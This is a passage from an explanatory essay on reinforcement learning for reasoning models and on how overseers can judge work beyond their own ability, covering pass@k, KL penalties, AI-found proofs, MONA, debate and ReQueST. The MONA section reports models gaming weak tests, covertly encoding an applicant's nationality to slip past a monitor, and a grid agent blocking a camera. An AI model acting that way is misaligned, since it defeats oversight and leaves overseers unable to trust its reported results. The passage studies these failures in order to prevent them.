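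The trained models scored higher at k = 1, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR of the time made models better at finding solutions they already had but made them lose some others. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

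### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it receives about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to what the model learns from rewards. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, these are the problems for which the model most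 needs a new approach.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often groups of eight contain no success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with no success |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

Zhou argues that models lose rare solutions this way. While a hard problem keeps yielding empty groups, training on easier problems changes the parameters that all problems share and makes the model's outputs less varied in general. The rare solution can disappear before the model has sampled it often enough for training to reinforce it.

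The KL penalty doesn't require this loss. If the penalty is 0.1 times the divergence and a model solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time before training, the best policy under this penalty would solve it 98 percent of the time. But training rarely samples the correct solution, which it would have to reinforce to reach that policy.

A model can learn even from a group of attempts that all failed if the scoring is changed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave every failure a reward of −1 instead of 0 and calculated advantages so that the penalty still applies when every attempt fails. The penalty makes the wrong answers that the model tried less likely and all other answers more likely, without indicating which of those is correct. If a model gives one wrong answer 60 percent of the time, eliminating that answer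 makes each alternative 2.5 times as likely, including a correct one that nobody has seen yet. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks in this test.

### Gains that the totals conceal

A decline in pass@256 is the net result of gains on some problems and losses on others. Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through an ordinary RLVR run and found that some the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number that the base model had solved were no longer solved in 256 attempts. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent as the model's answers became less varied.

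They then shifted most of the training effort to problems that the model seldom or never solved. With this change, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, it stayed at 78.5 percent, compared with 68.7 percent under a standard method. Pass@1 improved somewhat less than it did with GRPO. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on one set of problems, so they show that the decline is avoidable in at least one setting.

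In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) argues that training cannot improve a model without making it worse at something. Liu models training as shifting probability among a fixed set of strategies shared by all problems. Suppose algebra solves 60 percent of problems, geometry solves the other 40 percent, and a system chooses between them at random. Using algebra every time raises pass@1 from 50 to 60 percent but makes every geometry problem unsolvable. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the losses also reach the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one in pass@k at large k.

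The proof is sound, but Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is stronger than the proof supports. Liu's model fixes in advance which strategies exist and how well each one works, so it excludes what happened in the algebra experiment by Wang and colleagues, where practice made the steps more reliable. Liu also notes that the loss disappears if the system can adjust its strategy for each problem, which a language model can partly do because it reads the problem first.

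Other researchers report that training extended what models can solve. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 method from Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can do this. In their own June 2026 study, Cai and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with a little outside help. Each of the three rounds has the following steps.

1. Give the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
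2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve at all, favoring the easiest in each group.
3. Have a teacher write detailed solutions to these 20 problems, and train the model to imitate them.
4. Run GRPO on a range of problems near the edge of what the model can solve.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts each, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these. But 350 problems remained unsolved in total, rather than 312, so the trained models failed on about 38 problems that the base models had solved.

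The new patterns came from the teacher, whose 20 worked solutions per round gave the model approaches that its own sampling had not produced. Reinforcement learning then made those approaches reliable. The study compares base models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so it doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the choice of training problems. Results also varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, slightly above the curriculum's 33.3 percent.

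### What pass@k measures

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) emphasizes that pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows for any problem that a model has some chance of solving. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Three of the five base models in the curriculum study scored lower than that on AIME 2025, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. If so, some of the curriculum's gain may come from learning to finish and format answers. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they accepted a correct answer in any marked position, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

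Guessing doesn't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model had done so for 23 of its 25. Programming tests are also hard to pass by luck. Researchers have tried to automate the checking of reasoning with CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that the judging models' approval rate hardly changed when researchers inserted errors into the reasoning, so this measure can't yet show how much of the crossover comes from guessing.

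The crossover also depends on the task and the training method. In *INFUSER* (2026), a trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks but fell behind at k = 4 on BBEH, a test of general reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 because larger ones reward repeated guessing. This range avoids much of the noise but also leaves out the rare solutions that the argument is about.

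In practice, pass@256 detects solutions with a probability of roughly one in 256 or more. Making a one-in-256 solution certain takes 5.5 nats of KL divergence. A solution that the base policy gives once in a million attempts has a 0.03 percent chance of appearing in 256 attempts, but making it certain takes only 13.8 nats. A model could therefore learn to solve problems that its base model never solved in any experiment while staying within a limit of 20 nats per problem. Gains in pass@256 don't show that developers must lift a KL limit to get new abilities, nor do declines show that the abilities were never there.

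### Few judgments but many samples

An ability can lie within the limit and still be very hard to find. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of replies that overseers have to judge to find it from the number that the model has to generate. The paper's coverage coefficient, C, is the largest factor by which the best KL-penalized policy raises the probability of any reply, which is a stricter measure than the average used earlier.

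The number of judgments need not depend on C. Suppose that quality is a weighted sum of d features of a reply, with unknown weights. A method that deliberately tries informative replies needs a number of judgments that grows roughly as

d² / (acceptable shortfall)²

The learner can infer the weights from judgments of a few varied replies, and the same weights apply to every reply, however rare. This differs from the case where a fixed, imperfect reward model caused losses that grew with C, because here the learner can choose which replies to submit and overseers can judge them accurately on average.

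Knowing what a good reply would look like doesn't produce one, though. Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage raises the amount of generation needed. For quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with a KL penalty of β times the divergence and at least 1/β³ features, some cases require a number of samples on the order of

the smaller of C and e^(1/(2β))

unless the learner asks for judgments on at least an eighth of all possible replies. In the hard cases, a single hidden reply is much better than the rest. The learner can either keep sampling from the base policy until that reply appears, which takes about C draws, or search blindly through possible settings of the policy, which takes exponentially long in d.

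The second term in the bound comes from the KL penalty. The best penalized policy never makes a reply more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the base policy does, so a strong penalty keeps the target closer to the base policy and makes it easier to reach. Ignoring constants, the lower bound stops growing at about 150 when β = 0.1 and at about 70 billion when β = 0.02. A weaker penalty allows the target to be further from the base policy, but training still needs enough computing to reach it.

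Foster and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the best possible on both counts. It first samples many replies from the base policy but requests judgments only on pairs whose features differ in some direction that earlier judgments have left uncertain. Then, in each round of a second phase, it fits the weights to all the judgments so far, samples further to find a promising reply, and requests judgments on that reply and an ordinary one from the base policy. Training with an exploration bonus can save as many judgments, but no one knows how to compute the resulting policy efficiently in general.

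The learner needs far fewer samples if it can return to a partly written reply and try different continuations. Under an extra assumption about which policies the model can represent, the number of samples then depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of the coverage of the whole reply. In the algebra example, where each of the five steps has a 30 percent chance of being right, finding a full solution in one go takes about 410 attempts, but searching step by step takes only about three attempts per step. Step-by-step search remains practical even for 50 steps, when sampling a full solution in one go is not. It does require a way to check whether a partial solution is on the right track.

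These results apply to a simplified system in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, roughly like training only the last layer of a language model. Training that changes the features can also make the steps more reliable, as the algebra experiment showed, but the lower bound doesn't cover that kind of training.

### How closely current training holds models to a base policy

GRPO's standard formula includes a KL penalty toward a reference policy, usually the base policy, but Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit it. Chen and colleagues set the penalty to zero. Wang and colleagues monitored the divergence but did not penalize it. Both teams work with open models, and the leading companies may use different, unpublished settings.

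Recipes without the penalty usually keep clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. This keeps the policy near its most recent version but doesn't limit its distance from the starting point, so changes can add up over many rounds. If each round made a behavior 20 percent more likely, 38 rounds would make it about 1,000 times as likely.

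The penalty hardly protects rare skills, so removing it does them less harm than one might expect. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time. A policy that always solves the problem diverges from the base policy by 6.2 nats, while one that never solves it diverges by 0.002 nats. The penalty averages over the new policy's outputs, so it discourages making a rare solution common but does little to stop the solution from disappearing.

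More selective restraints work better. Zhou applies the penalty only to problems that the base model failed in all eight trial attempts, and lets the model learn freely from the rest. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and the number of problems solved given many attempts, compared with ordinary GRPO. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that ordinary training eliminates rare words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They reverse the order of the divergence penalty, so that it grows large when the policy nearly eliminates a word, and measure divergence from a filtered copy of the current policy instead of the base policy. Training then stayed stable for 3,000 steps, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.66 points higher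 than with earlier methods.

Neither restraint keeps a system within evaluated behavior. The first preserves whatever the base policy does on hard problems, and the second preserves variety in the policy's behavior, however far training has moved it. Once developers drop the penalty, the main remaining link to the base policy is that rewards can reinforce only behavior the system samples. This limit keeps the system from learning excellent solutions it never samples, but it doesn't protect against a harmful shortcut that the system occasionally samples and the checker accepts.

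## Judging work that overseers could not have produced

How far a system can safely learn from new behavior depends on how well someone can check that behavior. A common argument holds that powerful AI can be useful even under supervision, because judging work is often much easier than producing it. To be much more useful than people, a system has to produce things they couldn't have produced, but people may still be able to judge those things.

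In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding the two factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone in the audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes.

Limiting an AI to what trusted humans would have done rules out answers like Cole's until somebody finds them, while limiting it to what overseers judge to be good allows them as soon as somebody checks them. The AI has to write an answer before anyone can check it, so developers have to let it go beyond evaluated behavior in a setting where a bad answer does no damage, such as mathematics.

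### Games with an exact score

The best-known early example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. In 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write in *MONA* that no human overseer could have predicted how good the move was. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, and according to DeepMind, its model of human players gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. Making such a move certain takes 9.2 nats, so move 37 alone would have fit within a 10-nat budget.

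AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, learned entirely by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Both systems could go beyond human play because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a score can be wrong, a baffling move that scores well may be a discovery or may have exploited an error, and people can't in general tell which.

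### Proofs that people had not found

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of n, its arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

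The proof made a new connection between two fields. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more unit distances. It proved that suitable systems exist with tools that number theorists knew well but were surprised to see used on points in a plane. People checked the proof by reading it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, credits two mathematicians with verifying it, and outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

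The second result was a formula that gives a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian of such a map is a determinant built from its derivatives. If it is a nonzero constant, the map has an inverse near every point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao on his blog What's new, states the conjecture that a single polynomial map would then reverse the original everywhere. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample, which is in three dimensions, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it.

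A reader can check the counterexample by calculating nine derivatives, confirming that their determinant is constant, and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance because it sends two different points to the same place. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* makes these checks with a short piece of code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Others had posted checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement. Tao notes that the map is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

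The third result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two formulas that differ only in their signs. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) calculates both for a square table of the numbers 1 to 9. The determinant adds some products and subtracts others, giving 0, while the permanent adds them all, giving 450. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the work for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method that uses only addition and multiplication (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such method could be efficient.

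On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. The Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that for more than 40 years, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an m-by-m table requires more than about m² × log m operations. The new proofs show that the number of operations required eventually outgrows every polynomial in m. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

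Here a program, Lean, did most of the checking. It verified every step in the 73,000 lines of code that accompany Anthropic's 70-page paper. Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, so people still have to read the formal statement and its definitions. The choice of arithmetic matters, for example, because when 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus mean the same thing, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Still, reading a statement is far less work than reading a proof, and people had failed to find this proof for 47 years.

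The argument holds up very well in mathematics, but mathematics is unusually favorable to it. A correct formal statement covers everything that bears on whether a theorem is true, which leaves no room for the hidden harm that quantilizers guard against. Few other tasks have such a complete test. For example, a drug can pass every planned trial and still have a side effect that nobody thought to look for.

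### Correct but poorly understood

A proof that has been completely checked may still not give people the understanding they want from it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. The 2026 results vary by this standard. In the companion paper to the unit distance proof, Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes". The Jacobian counterexample came with less insight. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows that simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but the numbers multiplying them remain unexplained.

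STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The organizers worried about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. The STOC call for papers accepts only human authors, each on at most five submissions. Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

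STOC submissions roughly doubled despite the limit on submissions, from about 800 in each of the two previous years to 1,665 on the public list for 2027. Faster production strains the slowest part of judging, which is deciding what matters and what to do next. Overseers who approve a correct result without understanding it also have trouble judging work that builds on it, unless that work comes with its own complete check.

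### When the judges disagree

Judging a research proposal is much harder than checking a proof, because no program can check whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had given scores at least two points apart and felt strongly confident.

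Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's preference on 60 percent of pairs, and the other models scored close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would match the researcher's preference on 77 percent of pairs, based on comparing the preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

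Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

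The human judgments were shaky too. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterward was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. If every pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability a and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

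a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers make mistakes independently, agreement of 53 percent means that each is right only about 62 percent of the time. The figure could be lower if they tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whose preferences were right.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to broader analyses they mention, AI now judges experiments better than human experts do. AI research judgment may therefore be better than TASTE suggests, at least in study design.

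Judgments of unusual ideas are especially hard to interpret, because an idea can get a low rating either because it is poor or because people can't see its value until someone tries it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that research communities went on to do. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below human papers from 2026, especially on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign that those directions were weaker, not that researchers had missed opportunities. That is the more likely explanation for most of the proposals, but experts would also have given AlphaGo's move 37 a low rating.

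### Rewarding only what overseers can foresee

Unreliable judgment does more damage when the system can influence it. Over several steps, a system can make later checks easier to pass. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, by which they mean a strategy that scores well, needs at least two steps together, and is one the system's designers would object to. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the incentive for such strategies even when the overseer can't detect them.

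Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

MONA instead favors the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later on, made without seeing the results. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight instead of from later results.

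| First step | Immediate reward | Later reward | Overseer's approval | True later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brilliant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tamper with a later check | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 0.7 for the familiar step, 0.8 for the brilliant step and 1.0 for tampering, so it learns to tamper and achieves nothing of value. MONA compares 0.7, 0.2 and 0 for the same three steps, so it learns the familiar one. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the tampering, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in it. But the overseer also sees little benefit in the brilliant step, so MONA misses the extra 0.1 that step would have achieved. If the overseer came to expect more than 0.7 from the brilliant step, MONA would choose it, even if the overseer hadn't thought of it.

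Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA exactly the same rewards at each step.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower recorded reward but did better on good hidden tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

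The second setting used invented loan applications. An applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewrite alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. The model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalized this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

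The third was a simple grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score with two boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's approval. As the errors grew, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, there was a planning distance long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

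The protection depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model, and the system soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. They describe a range of ways to arrive at approval, from most to least restrictive.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Plans the system can learn | Main weakness |
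|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task without the AI | Plans the overseer could carry out | Rules out the most good plans |
| Estimates the step's value if the AI continues | Plans whose point the overseer can see | The overseer may misjudge them |
| Asks a prediction market or research team | Plans whose point those experts can see | Experts may count on a hack without mentioning it |
| Finishes the task and counts the result | Plans that work in the overseer's hands | The AI may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
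| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | Plans that work in the simulator | The AI can learn hacks that work there |
| Lets the AI finish in the real world | Everything ordinary reinforcement learning allows | No protection |

The first row requires an overseer who could produce the whole plan, while the second requires only an overseer who can judge it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

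### What MONA gives up

MONA can outperform the people it learns from. If approval for each step equals the value of letting an expert take over afterward, MONA picks the step that would be best if the expert took over next. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert from any starting point. If approval reflected perfect foresight, the policy would be optimal.

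Imperfect foresight costs more on longer tasks. Suppose that the rewards themselves are accurate, and that the overseer's estimate of what the best policy could still achieve is never wrong by more than ε. At each step, MONA may overrate its chosen action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so it loses at most 2ε. Over T steps the loss is at most

2 × ε × T

An error of 0.01 could therefore lead to a loss of up to 1.0 over 50 steps. Random errors would usually lead to a much smaller loss, but a plan whose early steps all look pointless could produce large errors in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues say move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

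MONA also doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. But with smaller steps, more of the plan is still to come when the overseer judges each one, so the overseer needs more foresight. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Asking the system to explain its plan could lead the overseer to approve a brilliant step, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can also make single-step hacking more likely.

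In January 2025, MONA's designers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the rewards. The designers think MONA may become necessary once systems can hide hacks from their monitors. Their experiments support the central claim about incentives, but the longest tasks took place in a toy grid world and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on the long projects that AI agents now carry out.

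### Training a strong system with weak supervision

MONA restricts the system to plans that overseers can already follow. Other researchers want reliable judgments about work that overseers can't follow unaided. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked what happens when a weak supervisor, in this case a small language model, trains a more capable system.

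1. Train the weak model on correct answers to a task.
2. Have it label new examples, including some that it gets wrong.
3. Train a strong model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

recovered share = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

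If the weak model scores 60 percent, the strong model trained on its labels 75 percent, and a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers 90 percent, training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 often outperformed a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2. When training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks. But reward models trained this way typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to extend the ability to judge work.

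The strong model can beat its supervisor because it learned much of what it needs in earlier training, and the labels mostly indicate which task to do. Scattered mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out, much as they did among the chess players. The main objection is that human mistakes may not be scattered. If overseers consistently prefer confident answers, a strong model can learn to predict that preference instead of the truth, and stronger models may be better at it. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the strong models in their experiments imitated the errors of small models.

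Anthropic has since used language models as researchers on the same problem. This research suits automation because the experimenters have the correct answers and can calculate the recovered share. An overseer judging work beyond human ability would not have them, so a method could score well in these experiments and then fail on that work without anyone noticing.

### Letting two systems argue

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way for people to judge answers to hard questions. One AI gives an answer and divides its argument into parts. Another AI challenges one part as wrong, and the first defends that part by dividing it again. They continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to check.

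If each argument has ten parts, six rounds are enough to reach any one of a million basic claims, and the judge sees only 60 of them. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to make this advantage precise. A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can settle problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which contains all of NP and which most researchers believe is much larger.

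Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and they could quote from the text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 percent without any help to 88 percent, and language-model judges' accuracy from 48 percent to 76 percent. However, the judges lacked information rather than ability, and a quotation can supply a missing fact much more easily than the skill to follow a difficult argument.

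The main objection is that an argument can contain an error nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after human debates about difficult physics questions. Suppose that one of a million basic claims is false and the honest debater doesn't know which. If the honest debater chooses at random which claim to examine in each of the six rounds, they would reach the false one once in a million debates. They may therefore know that the conclusion is wrong and still lose. Rejecting every argument in which a flaw would be hard to locate would also mean rejecting many long arguments that are sound.

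Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version, the second debater assigns a probability to each part of the argument and doesn't have to identify the false one. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A mathematical proof with a million essential steps fails that condition, though a proof checker can check it. It is unknown whether arguments about research plans or business strategy usually meet the condition.

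## Asking overseers about behavior before it happens

Overseers can wait to evaluate a proof or an essay until the system has written it, because reading it does no harm. They need to evaluate a dangerous action, such as a robot driving off a cliff, before it happens. They can do this by judging a picture or a simulation of the action and adding that judgment to the evaluated data. The reward model then has an example where it previously had to extrapolate, and overseers can permit or forbid the behavior before any system has tried it.

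### Questions from an imagined world

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It has the following steps:

1. Record what happens when a system acts in the environment, for example at random. Use the recordings to train an environment model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action taken.
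2. Use the environment model to compose an imagined trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.
3. Ask the user to label each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels. Their average prediction serves as the reward model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad.
6. Deploy an agent that uses the environment model to plan ahead and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

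The ideal question to ask is the one whose answer would most improve the final agent, but finding it is intractable because it requires averaging over every trajectory the improved agent might follow. ReQueST instead generates four types of query.

| Query | How ReQueST chooses it | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | The networks disagree most about its labels | Settling the disagreement |
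| High-scoring | It has the highest predicted reward | Exposing bad behavior that the reward model overrates |
| Low-scoring | It has the lowest predicted reward | Adding examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings |
| Novel | It is furthest from the trajectories already labeled | Covering behavior for which the networks' disagreement is a poor guide |

High-scoring queries are meant to find the errors that cause overoptimization. In the earlier example, a random check of 500 replies would probably miss the slick answers. A search for the highest-scoring reply might have to generate thousands of candidates, but it would return a slick answer, and an overseer would have to judge only that one.

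An unrestricted search could also produce scenes that make no sense to the user. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory with the highest value of

usefulness + λ × ln(probability under the environment model)

where usefulness is the quantity that the query type maximizes, such as disagreement or predicted reward. A larger λ makes the queries more realistic but keeps them closer to events the recordings already cover. The best setting varied by task. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when every imagined trajectory followed the environment model's predictions exactly. In a test with handwritten digits, a moderate penalty worked best.

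The clearest result came from a navigation task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, in the final test. The baseline methods could query overseers only about places the agent reached in training, so they never learned about the trap. ReQueST could query them about any place in the square. Its reward model learned to recognize all the unsafe states without the agent visiting any of them, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baselines recognized none of them, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

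The high-scoring queries also exposed an error in the reward model. The example routes had gone up and to the right to reach the goal, and the model had learned to reward continuing in that direction past the goal. Its first high-scoring queries were therefore in the far corner, and the labels for those queries corrected the error.

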